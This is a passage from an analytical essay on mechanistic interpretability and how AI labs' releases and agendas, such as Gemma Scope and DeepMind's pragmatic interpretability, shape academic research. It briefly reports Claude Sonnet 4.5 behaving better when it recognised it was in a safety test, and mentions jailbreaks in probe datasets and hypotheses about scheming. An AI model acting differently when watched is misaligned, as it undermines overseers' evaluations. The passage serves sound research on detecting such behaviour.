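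Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue from the other end that closed models make poor objects of science. They give three reasons:

- The provider can change or withdraw the model. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023.
- A commercial product may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters and search, so researchers can't tell which part produced the behaviour.
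- The provider withholds the activations and usually most of the output probabilities.

They conclude that closed models can't support mechanistic research at all, and that open weights are enough for some questions while others also require training data or checkpoints. They answer the objection that only closed models are state of the art by arguing that outsiders can't reliably compare closed models with others, so reported performance is a weak reason to choose one. Trott is one of the authors, and another works at EleutherAI, whose Pythia models they recommend.

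This reply works better for research on language models in general than for safety research. A more reliable answer about Pythia doesn't help a regulator who needs to know whether a particular product hides its reasoning. Michaelov and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting the use of closed models to prove that a behaviour exists and to study harms from systems in use. The three problems they describe affect everyone who has to take a published graph of Haiku on trust, but not Anthropic's staff, who can keep the version of Claude they study unchanged and read its activations.

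Others hold that only work on current systems matters for safety. One reason to take this seriously is Barez and colleagues' warning that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand may widen as models grow. If the dangerous behaviours appear first in the most capable systems, a detailed account of GPT-2 could be correct and still fail to explain them. The weakness of this view is that systems don't stay current for long. A finding about Sonnet 4.5 also has to carry over to its successors, and researchers can test that only if the method works on more than one model. The Jacobian lens passed a partial test of this kind, which outsiders could run because they had an open model to try it on.

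The disagreement is sharpest over what someone can claim from a result on a small model. A small model is enough to show that a tool can fail, and *The Model Organism Lottery* showed this with billion-parameter models. But showing that a tool would catch deception in a frontier system requires testing it on a model capable of deception, and the best open-weight models are probably the closest that outsiders can get.

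## How laboratories influence what academics study

A company that publishes a dictionary makes some questions easier to study than others. Google DeepMind has also suggested problems for outsiders to work on, announced that a training course would use its dictionaries, and said publicly which kinds of interpretability research it considers worthwhile. The company's actions are much easier to document than academics' responses to them. Most of the evidence concerns Google DeepMind because it has released the most dictionaries and explained its views in the most detail.

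### Supply

By the earlier estimates, one wide dictionary costs about $210 to train and the whole Gemma Scope suite over $100,000. Both are free to download, so the release saves the most money for researchers who need every layer, as Lieberum and colleagues intended. They noted that earlier work on modern models had mostly used SAEs for the residual stream at a single layer, and considered a comprehensive suite essential for ambitious uses such as circuit analysis.

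*When Safety Speaks a Language*, for example, used dictionaries for all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. On a model without released dictionaries, the team would first have had to train 42 of them, which would cost several thousand dollars under the same assumptions. A group without that money can do the full study on Gemma or a smaller study on another model.

The releases also affect which questions are easy to study on a given model. Gemma Scope 2 supports circuit tracing, for instance, while Qwen-Scope, which has no transcoders, is better suited to identifying which concepts are present. Neither suite helps researchers study when a feature forms, because neither company has published training checkpoints for its models.

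Demand from researchers also influences what laboratories release. Google DeepMind describes Gemma Scope 2 as a response to a surge of work using SAEs, and says it was encouraged by the quality of outside research that used the first release.

Google DeepMind chose a few outsiders to test the first Gemma Scope dictionaries early, which gave them a head start on projects that used the dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues thank Javier Ferrando and Oscar Balcells Obeso, among others, for this testing. Later in 2024, the two published a study with Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind's team that used Gemma Scope to find latents that indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing.

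### Two lists of open problems

Google DeepMind ended the technical paper for each release with a list of problems it hoped others would work on. The first list, which Nanda wrote, has 25 entries, and the second has 22.

| Group of problems | 2024 | 2025 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding SAEs | 5 | 4 | Adds multi-layer dictionaries and Matryoshka training |
| Practical tasks and model behaviour | 4 | 7 | Adds hallucinations, unfaithful reasoning and hidden goals |
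| Testing SAEs for faults | 5 | 4 | Drops whether SAEs find "true" concepts; adds a search for tasks with simple baselines |
| Finding circuits | 3 | 3 | Moves addition from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 3 4B |
| Older questions about models | 5 | 4 | Adds whether SAEs can detect traces of fine-tuning |
| Improving SAEs | 3 | 0 | Drops the whole group |

Google DeepMind explains that the second list reflects how its views changed over the year. It had become less excited about new SAE architectures and more interested in using SAEs to debug strange behaviour.

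Research on addition shows how hard it is to trace a later paper to a list. In his entry, Nanda asks what algorithm Gemma 2 2B uses to add, but he cites a 2023 study of arithmetic by Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues, so researchers were already studying the topic. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes addition in Gemma 2 2B, but it compares methods for locating a circuit and doesn't explain the algorithm. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark of MIT proposed an algorithm in February 2025, but for three other models, GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

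Academics therefore worked on the question without making the suggested model, Gemma 2 2B, their main subject. They had a good reason, since it is much worse at addition than Llama 3.1 8B. In the second list, the question is whether a larger Gemma model uses an algorithm like the one Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so by then another company's result had helped define the problem.

The entry on fine-tuning has a clearer connection to later work. The first list includes the question of what fine-tuning does to a model's internals and cites a 2024 study by Samyak Jain and colleagues. The second adds the question about traces and cites *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Julian Minder and colleagues. Nanda, who wrote the list, worked with outside researchers on that paper, and the collaboration probably mattered more than the list.

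The closest match is a third entry, which asks whether features persist between adjacent layers. Balagansky's team studied that question in 2024 using Gemma Scope, and their result may depend on the suite's shared random seed. Even in this case, the team could have had the idea before reading the list.

A paper that came out after the list and fits one of its entries wasn't necessarily prompted by it, particularly when the entries are so broad. Almost any paper that uses SAEs on a language model would fit one of the 25 entries. Many entries also cite earlier papers as starting points, so work on those problems would probably have continued without a list. Better evidence would come from asking authors how they chose their topic, or from comparing work on the listed problems with work on similar ones that Nanda left out.

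Company researchers also write some agendas with people at universities and non-profits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, appeared in a journal in September 2025 and has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and non-profits such as Apollo Research and EleutherAI.

### Course material

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, trains people who want to do technical work on AI safety and publishes its exercises online. In a footnote to the announcement of Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind said that ARENA's material would switch from the company's 2024 dictionaries to the new ones. This shows that the course was already using the earlier dictionaries, but not that the switch took place.

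Callum McDougall, who led the work on Gemma Scope 2, also wrote much of ARENA's interpretability material. This gives the laboratory that supplies the dictionaries an unusually direct way to reach beginners. The connection may be innocent, since someone who knows a set of dictionaries well is a good choice to write exercises about them, and a course needs dictionaries that are free and well documented.

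Students who finish the exercises have working code for one family of models, and many will probably reuse it in their first project. Nobody seems to have measured how many do. Researchers could look at which models people use in their first papers, comparing those who took the course with similar people who didn't, before and after the material changed.

### The test on harmful prompts

Google DeepMind also influences the field through its assessments of methods. The most consequential came in March 2025, when its interpretability team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) reported that SAEs had failed a practical test and that it would give SAE research lower priority.

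The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, even if a jailbreak stopped the model from refusing. The team compared two kinds of probe on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B:

ordinary probe: score = w · x + b

sparse SAE probe: score = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + v_k f_k + b

The ordinary probe learns a weight for each of the 3,584 numbers in the activation x, while the sparse probe can use only the strengths f of k selected latents. The team expected sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts because a probe with thousands of weights can rely on accidental differences between harmful and harmless examples, such as punctuation, that may disappear in new data. A probe limited to a few latents for concepts such as danger or violence should be less prone to this.

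To test that prediction, the team changed both the sources of the prompts and the ways it disguised them:

| | Training prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role-play and a computer-generated suffix | Two others |
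| Instructions that make a harmful text harmless | Count its words; ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals; suggest synonyms for its key words |

The last row matters because a probe that only detects violent words would wrongly flag a request to count the words in a violent text. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 held-out examples of the same kinds and 3,850 unfamiliar ones.

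Smith and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training and held-out examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes with a single latent couldn't fit the training examples well. With about 20 latents, sparse probes did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of the prediction.

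Gemma Scope's dictionaries for the tuned model had not been trained on real conversations, so the team trained them further on chat responses, but this closed only about half the gap. The team also trained ordinary probes on the dictionary's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. These probes lost less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. If these losses are in AUROC, the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20, so the dictionary was discarding information that the probe needed.

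SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the latents that best separated the two sources responded to question marks, because Alpaca contained questions and all the harmful prompts were instructions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison. This also kept the ordinary probes from learning them, so the test slightly understates how useful the SAEs were.

Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why the sparse probes did worse than ordinary ones. Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the dictionary could be accurate and still be of little use here. Or the concept may exist and the SAE may have failed to learn it. The researchers also became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat an ordinary probe.

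Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, pressed this last point in an exchange with Nanda. He argued that even if a dictionary divided a model's activations perfectly into understandable concepts, its sparse probes might generalise no better. On this view, the experiment tested whether simple classifiers generalise well, not whether SAEs find a model's concepts. Marks thought a fairer test would have people read the latents and decide which ones the classifier may use. Nanda replied that a narrow loss wouldn't have worried him, but that a large gap suggested the SAEs had missed the relevant concepts or that harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts.

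### From one result to a programme

Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone wasn't enough for the team to change direction. They also cited negative findings by Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Farrell and colleagues on making models forget information, and Wu and colleagues on steering. Smith's team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they beat other methods.

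They decided to pause fundamental SAE research and study other subjects, such as models trained to deceive and models that reason before they answer. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but still thought them useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. They wanted others to keep working on SAEs, preferably by investigating known faults instead of improving the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction.

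By the time Rob Wiblin interviewed Nanda for a podcast in July 2025, Nanda had moved away from the hope that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models. On 1 December, his team at Google DeepMind set out an alternative in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and called on researchers in industry and academia to join it. Nanda presented the argument the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

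The programme begins with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. Researchers then choose a "proxy task", something measurable on a current model that would show progress towards the goal. They try simple methods first, including changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe or adding a steering vector. They develop more complicated ones only when these fail.

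The team's main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because the model recognised that it was in a test. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Google DeepMind acknowledges that such a direction might also carry concepts related to misbehaviour, which would make the change harder to interpret, but doubts that this happened here.

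Academics who follow this advice will stop using SAEs by default and depend less on dictionaries, because most of the simple methods don't use one. But they will need more capable models than the very small ones they often study, because the team looks for behaviour resembling that of future systems. The team considers GPT-2 small artificial enough that a project on it needs a stronger justification than usual.

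The Google DeepMind team anticipated the suspicion that it was trying to prove its worth to Google. It replied that it has a lot of autonomy and believes in the approach on its merits, and that people outside AI companies had argued for something similar. It also acknowledged that its access to frontier models and computing gives it advantages that outsiders lack, but still considered the approach broadly applicable. Outsiders can check that claim more easily than the team's account of its motives, since they can try the methods on open models.

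Later the same month, the company released Gemma Scope 2. In the announcement to researchers on 22 December, Google DeepMind repeated that it had deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs but hoped the suite would be useful to others. The technical paper is dated September, so most of the work must have come before the December call. The release is also compatible with that call, because the team was recommending SAEs for finding hypotheses while advising most people against trying to build better ones. The second list of open problems makes the same distinction.

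### Whether academics followed

There seems to be no published count of academic SAE papers before and after March 2025, so we can't tell whether output fell, held steady or grew. Research continued into 2026, with studies by Gerasimov, Korznikov, Ognev and their colleagues.

Much of this work examines the faults of SAEs, as Smith and colleagues had recommended. But Paulo and Belrose, and Heap and colleagues, had reported such faults before that recommendation, and their papers alone would have given researchers enough reason to look for more.

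Even a complete count of SAE papers would be hard to interpret. A project that began before March 2025 could be published a year later, so a change of direction would show up slowly. The number of interpretability papers is also changing, so the share that use SAEs is more useful than the count. If SAE papers went from 40 out of 100 in one year to 60 out of 200 in the next, their number would grow by half while their share fell from 40% to 30%. Checking whether academics had followed Google DeepMind's advice would also require separating papers that improve SAEs from papers that merely use them, since the company discouraged only the first kind.

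The label caught on faster than research could have changed. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), published in the same month as the call, lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate agenda and associates it with people including Nanda and Marks, as well as the philosopher David Chalmers. Because a survey can put existing work under a new heading, this is evidence that the phrase spread, but not that anyone changed projects.

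Other suppliers continued to release SAEs after Google DeepMind lost interest in them. Alibaba published Qwen-Scope in May 2026, more than a year after the negative result, and individual researchers kept making dictionaries for new models.

### Influence in the other direction

Companies also took much of their agenda from outside researchers. In 2023, around the time Anthropic published its first dictionaries, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, working outside the large companies, showed that SAEs could find interpretable features in small language models. In 2024 Marks, then at Northeastern University, and colleagues published a method for finding circuits made of SAE latents. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind hoped to enable circuit analysis that they describe as essentially scaling up this method to larger models. An academic method therefore helped determine what Google DeepMind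 used its computing power for.

Gemma Scope 2 uses several techniques that outsiders developed or refined. Google DeepMind credits its transcoders to a 2024 paper by Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski, who were both at universities, and Nanda. The company also gave some dictionaries a short final round of training that takes into account their effect on the model's predictions, using a method from Dan Braun and colleagues that Adam Karvonen later refined. Some of these outsiders had worked with Nanda, so it isn't always clear whether an idea came from inside or outside the company.

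Academic criticism also influenced the laboratories. When Smith and colleagues explained why they were putting SAEs aside, they relied on outside negative results as well as their own. They also noted that SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, had adopted an unlearning test by Farrell and colleagues, so later dictionaries could be evaluated with a test devised by critics. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind credits several people with making its points first, including Jacob Steinhardt, Stephen Casper and Chris Potts, who have all worked at universities.

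Google DeepMind had invited such criticism. Both lists of open problems include a group on "red-teaming" SAEs, or looking for ways they fail. Nanda's list includes questions on how robust claims about the meaning of latents are and whether SAEs learn false combinations of concepts. Researchers who reported failures in Google DeepMind's SAEs were therefore working on problems that the company had proposed.

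### Replies to the pragmatic programme

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of a theory before inventing it. Google DeepMind's team had already agreed that some researchers should do undirected work, but thought the field had too much of it because researchers enjoy it.

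Four days after the call, Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI's interpretability team. Gao defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He argues that some hypotheses, such as that a model is scheming, are hard to confirm or rule out from the model's behaviour. He also argues that future systems may differ greatly from current ones, so a safety method is more likely to keep working, or to give warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

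Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a latent's activity with what its written explanation predicts, or disable everything outside a circuit, and measure how much worse the model becomes. Every known method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so there is a lot of room for measurable progress. But a partial success on a strict test looks less impressive in print than a high score on a lenient one, so Gao wants the field to reward rigour more.

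As evidence of progress, Gao compares the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small with circuits from newer work at OpenAI. The GPT-2 circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. The newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But OpenAI trained those models from scratch to have few connections so that they would be easy to interpret, while researchers had to take GPT-2 small as they found it. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the technique could extend to existing models.

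One commenter replied that nobody can hold all the details of a large model in mind, and argued that anyone who settles for good but incomplete answers is doing pragmatic research, whatever they call it. Another thought it was healthy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking different approaches, as long as both kept publishing.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) offers a third approach, in which researchers train an AI assistant to interpret another model. In its example, an encoder compresses the model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions about the model's behaviour from that list alone. The researchers can check many of the answers by running the model. Sparse concepts are useful here because people can read them, whether or not they are the model's true units. Training a good assistant takes a lot of data and computing, so if the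 approach succeeds, academics may come to depend on released assistants as they now depend on released dictionaries.

Another critic warns in *the pragmatic interpretability trap* that competition with simple baselines will select the wrong work. Because interpretability methods have overhead that prompting doesn't, the critic expects projects to survive for improving a score rather than for explaining something. The warning is most relevant to academics, who need publishable results. Yet without baselines, Kantamneni and colleagues would have credited SAEs with some successes that simpler methods could match. Reviewers can compare methods on a task and still value explanations, as long as they don't treat a loss on one task as proof that an explanation is worthless.

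These replies suggest that the laboratories had no single message. Employees of two large companies disagreed in public within a week, and academics could find support for either position. But the debate still began with a statement from one company, and Gao's main evidence came from work at another.

### Subsidy, tilt and direction

"Capture" is a stronger claim than "influence". The term comes from the study of regulation, where a regulator is captured if it serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Academic research would be captured if researchers favored questions or conclusions that served the companies over those they would otherwise judge important or true.

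Two studies have tried to measure industry's influence on AI research more broadly. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson looked at industry's share of talent, computing and results. The proportion of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's, and examined how many computer science professors at four universities had received money from such companies. Neither measure shows that industry has captured academic research, because a researcher with industry funding may reach the same conclusions as one without. Funding records would also miss most of the help discussed here, because researchers don't have to declare a downloaded dictionary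 as a grant.

It helps to separate three kinds of influence by what each would do to the research:

| Kind | What happens | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful subsidy | Researchers do work they already wanted to do, at lower cost | More work with dictionaries, little loss of other work, and no shortage of critical results |
| Unintended tilt | Researchers choose questions because the tools exist | Topics that follow the coverage of releases, and neglect of questions that researchers rate highly but have no tools for |
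| Deliberate direction | A company uses access, money or conditions to steer the work | Selective access, restrictive terms, or fewer unwelcome findings from people with ties to the company |

The size of the first two effects together could be estimated by comparing a model that gains a suite with a similar one that doesn't:

effect = (change in SAE share for the model with a suite) − (change for the model without one)

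Suppose SAEs appear in 10% of interpretability papers on Gemma before a release and in 40% afterwards, while their share of papers on Qwen rises from 10% to 20%. The estimated effect of the release is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points. This estimate will be too high if people who already planned to use SAEs switch from Qwen to Gemma. Alibaba's 2026 release provides a second test because it supplied a suite of SAEs for models that researchers were already using. To determine whether releases change what researchers study or only help with work they had already chosen, one would also have to ask them what they would have studied if every model had equally good tools.

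The evidence is strong that laboratories subsidize academic research by releasing dictionaries, since researchers use them and few could have afforded to make a suite themselves. The releases probably also steer academics toward the models they cover, though this effect is unmeasured. In one case, the release of Gemma Scope 2 led to another study of the same model, an audit of the release's labels.

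There is less evidence that laboratories deliberately direct academic research. In its December call, Google DeepMind tried to persuade people and attached no conditions. Gemma Scope's licence doesn't restrict what users may conclude. People who had worked on Gemma Scope helped write the unfavourable study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and Google DeepMind published a negative result of its own. Qwen-Scope's ban on interfering with a model's capabilities comes closer to direction, but it exempts scientific research.

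Critical papers about SAEs are a weak test of capture, however, because they do Google little harm. A stronger test would be whether academics would publish a finding that threatened a company's business, such as evidence from Gemini's internals that the model conceals its reasoning from users. Academics can't look for such evidence, because Google hasn't released Gemini's weights. A company could therefore prevent outsiders from investigating an awkward question by declining to release the model, without influencing their choice of topics.

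## Ways to depend less on laboratory releases

Academics can't make Google publish Gemini's weights, but they can reduce how much they need from laboratories. They can train dictionaries with less compute or do without them, choose models with a public training history, or run experiments on hardware that someone else maintains. These options address different parts of the dependence, and none removes it completely.

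### One dictionary for several layers

Lieberum and colleagues trained separate SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2. Neighbouring layers often have similar activations, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so much of this work is repetitive. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, instead train one SAE for each group of similar layers:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens and measure the average angle between the residual-stream vectors of each pair of layers.
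2. Start with every layer in its own group and keep merging the two closest groups, judging closeness by their least similar layers.
3. For each possible number of groups, find the largest angular distance within each group and average these distances. Choose the smallest number of groups for which the average is below 0.2.
4. Train one SAE per group on a billion tokens, taking each activation from a randomly chosen layer in the group.

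Training one SAE per group of layers instead of one per layer reduces the total compute from A + L·T to A + G·T, where A is the compute for running the model, T is the compute for training one SAE, L is the number of layers, and G is the number of groups. In tests on three Pythia models, the total for the largest fell from about 12.5 × 10¹⁸ operations to 5.8 × 10¹⁸.

| Model | Layers | Groups | Saving |
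|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 6 | 42.5% |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 9 | 53.3% |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 6 | 53.7% |

Grouping layers raised the share of variance left unexplained by about 1.5 percentage points. That share reached 18.2% in Pythia 1B, where replacing the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions raised next-token loss by 6.4%. Training a smaller SAE for every layer with the same amount of computing raised the loss by 8.1%, so grouping layers saved computing with less harm to the model's predictions than shrinking dictionaries did. Automatic labels for the grouped-layer SAEs scored about as well as those for ordinary SAEs.

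Grouping helps researchers who want to cover a whole model, but not those who need a dictionary for only one layer. It also relies on the assumption that neighbouring layers share concepts, so researchers can't use a grouped dictionary to test whether they do. Ghilardi and colleagues worked only on the residual stream. Grouping would probably work less well for transcoders, because each MLP layer computes a different function.

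### Carrying a dictionary to another model

Researchers can also adapt an existing dictionary to a new model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this for pairs of models from the same family. They learned two maps between the models' residual streams, one from the larger model down to the smaller and one back up:

down(h) = P↓ h + b↓

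up(h) = P↑ h + b↑

The maps between the two models were trained to match the models' activations on the same text and to roughly undo each other. To use the small model's SAE on the large model, one maps an activation down with P↓, runs the SAE and maps the result back up with P↑. Multiplying out these steps gives an ordinary SAE for the large model, with encoder matrix W_enc P↓ and decoder matrix P↑ W_dec.

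A transferred dictionary is too inaccurate to use as it is. For dictionaries moved from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the 9-billion one, the team reports unexplained variance of 0.21 to 0.42. One reason is that the smaller model represents a token with 2,304 numbers and the larger one with 3,584, so the transferred dictionary can't read or write anything outside a 2,304-dimensional part of the larger space.

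A transferred dictionary works better as a starting point for further training. An SAE for Pythia 160M that started from one for Pythia 70M explained about 90% of the variance with 30–50% less compute, counting the compute used to learn the maps. This comparison assumes that the activations are already stored. By the earlier estimate for Gemma 2 9B, training one dictionary takes 32 hours on an H100 and producing its activations takes another 52, so cutting the training by 40% would save only about 15% of the total time.

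Some latents also transfer better than others. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with new content but the same structure. Latents that responded to structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, while those that responded to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. A transferred dictionary is therefore likely to be weakest on specialised concepts that only the larger model has learned, which are often the reason for studying a larger model.

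Ognev and colleagues also fitted models from outside the original four families to their frozen shared dictionary, training only a new encoder and decoder for each. For Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces ordinary attention in three of every four blocks, the shared dictionary explained 97% as much variance as an SAE trained for that model alone. For Hunyuan-1.8B, which Tencent released after the team had trained the dictionary, it explained slightly more than the model's own SAE. The method mainly saves labelling work, since the new encoder and decoder are together as large as an ordinary SAE.

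*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which each model has a pair of adapters that translate its activations into a common space and back. A single SAE trained in that space on Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 also worked for OLMo without retraining. It retained 93.8–98.8% of the usefulness of separate SAEs. But a score of zero on this scale means the result of replacing the activation with zeros, which removes everything the model has computed up to that layer, so even a mediocre reconstruction would score well.

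Researchers who adopt a shared dictionary no longer have to wait for a company to release one for their model. But if everyone adopted the same one, a misleading latent could affect work on Qwen, Llama and Gemma at once.

### Models with public training data

EleutherAI's Pythia and the OLMo models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI come with their training data and intermediate checkpoints, which Gemma and Llama lack.

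Trott's finding that previous-token heads appear after about 1,000 training steps depended on public weights from multiple seeds and training checkpoints. The study used 576 sets of weights in total, across several model sizes, and ran on a 2022 Mac laptop. With a single finished model, Trott could have found such a head but not learned when it formed or whether its layer depended on the random starting weights. The integrated quirks in *The Model Organism Lottery* likewise depended on OLMo's public preference data.

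Researchers who have a model's training text can also use it to train their own dictionary. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, trained a cross-layer transcoder for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on Dolma, its public training corpus. Disabling the latents and paths identified in their graphs changed the model's output much more than disabling random ones. Their tool also finds the documents in Dolma most similar to a user's prompt, but similarity doesn't show that the model learned its answer from those documents. Establishing that would require retraining the model without them.

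Universities can afford to retrain small models. Training Pythia 160M takes about 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 200 hours on an H100 at the speed assumed earlier, which costs about $500. Small models use such processors less efficiently, so the real time and cost would be higher. For a few thousand dollars at most, a university could train one copy with dropout and one without, and test whether dropout produces backup heads, as Wang and colleagues suspected for GPT-2.

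Researchers who use fully open models still rely on someone to fund the larger ones, although a non-profit with no product to protect has less reason to withhold data. These models are also less capable than the best open-weight ones, so they may lack the behaviour researchers want to study. Michaelov and colleagues warn that the developer of any downloadable model can update it or take it down, so researchers should record when and where they got it and, if possible, keep a copy.

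### Remote experiments

Many academics can't run the largest open-weight models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs such models for them. Northeastern University developed NDIF with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Researchers use the service through NNsight, the library by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues.

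In the team's example, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in layer 16 to a high value, after which the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The experiment runs in five steps:

1. The researcher writes ordinary code that names the layer, the neurons and the new value, and marks the results to keep.
2. NNsight doesn't run the code straight away. It converts the code into an "intervention graph", a list of operations with the points at which they read from the model and write back to it.
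3. It sends the graph to NDIF as a small text file.
4. NDIF inserts the operations into the computation of a model that is already in memory and runs both together.
5. NDIF returns only the results that the researcher marked.

Researchers can run the same code on their own computers by changing one setting. For a model as large as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, NDIF splits the weights across many processors and sends every processor the whole graph, so researchers don't have to write code for the split. Many people share one loaded copy. On an ordinary university cluster, each of them would have to reserve machines and load the model separately.

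NDIF's service is free. Its *Get Started* page lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, and refers users to a status page for the current selection. *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, also from NDIF, features the 405-billion-parameter Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator. NDIF also offers to load other models, including checkpoints, on request. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the largest model on these lists is far behind the current frontier.

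NDIF makes researchers less dependent on small models, but it can host only models whose developers have published the weights. Claude and Gemini are absent for that reason, not because of a limit in NNsight. Very large models also still lack dictionaries. NDIF's users can patch components of the 405-billion-parameter Llama, train probes on it and steer it, but to study latents they still need an SAE that fits it. They also depend on NDIF's funding and choice of models, although a public funder has different interests from a company that sells AI.

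### Access to closed models

The same technique could in principle give outsiders access to a closed model. In 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager proposed "structured access", in which a developer gives researchers more than a model's text output but never its weights. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, presents NDIF as a way to do this. Outsiders would send intervention graphs to a host, which would keep the model, run the graphs on it and return the results.

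Bau accepts part of the case against publishing weights. A developer can't recall a model after release, and Bau cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people used to make child sexual abuse material. Hosted access avoids this problem because the host can cut off a user or update the model. Developers still worry about theft of the weights and loss of trade secrets.

To guard against theft, Bau proposes contracts and a limit on how much data users can download. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at 16-bit precision. If all users together could download 5 gigabytes a day, copying that much data would take at least 400 days, giving the host time to notice. The limit would hardly affect patching experiments, since a test of one attention head can return a single number.

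Training a dictionary would be harder under such a limit. The largest Llama 3.1 represents each token with 16,384 numbers, so the activations for 8 billion tokens at one layer take up about 260 terabytes, more than 300 times as much as the model. Outsiders would therefore have to train the dictionary on the host's machines. NNsight supports this, but the host would have to provide far more computing power than a patching experiment needs.

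A download limit does less to protect trade secrets, because a single residual-stream vector reveals the model's width and a list of layers reveals its depth. To address this, Bau proposes a neutral host that competes with neither the developer nor its customers. The host can keep the weights confidential, but it can't hide the architecture from researchers who need to know which component they are patching. The developer would have to accept some disclosure or limit what outsiders can see and therefore study.

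Bau treats closed models as a later use of NDIF and names no developer that had agreed to take part. Access to closed models through NDIF would have helped Neel Nanda's team find out why its replication of the Jacobian lens study failed on poems and arithmetic, because the team could have run the same code on both Claude and Qwen. Michaelov and colleagues report that they know of no provider that guarantees lasting access to a fixed version of a closed model, which any replication would need.

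Structured access is the only one of these remedies that would let outsiders examine a closed model's mechanisms, but it could increase the developer's influence over the research agenda. A company that approves each project can reject those it finds awkward and withdraw access after an unwelcome result. Nobody can do this to a researcher who has already downloaded the weights. Having an independent body choose the projects would reduce the problem, provided the developer agreed to accept its choices.

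### Working without a dictionary

Many questions don't require a dictionary at all. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, a software framework for such experiments, repeated a 2023 study of truth by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark on Llama 2 13B. They recorded the model's activations at the end of true and false statements and subtracted one average from the other:

v = mean(true statements) − mean(false statements)

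Adding the vector v to the activations for false statements moved the model towards calling them true. The shift was 0.88, compared with 0.85 in the original study, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 closes the whole gap between the model's usual responses to true and false statements. Subtracting v from the activations for true statements produced a shift of 0.98 in the opposite direction, compared with 0.97 in the original. The experiment required only the model's weights and a set of labelled sentences.

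The main alternatives to a dictionary each give up something different:

| Method | What it can show | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The activations contain some information, such as whether a statement is true | Whether the model uses the information; concepts that nobody thought to label |
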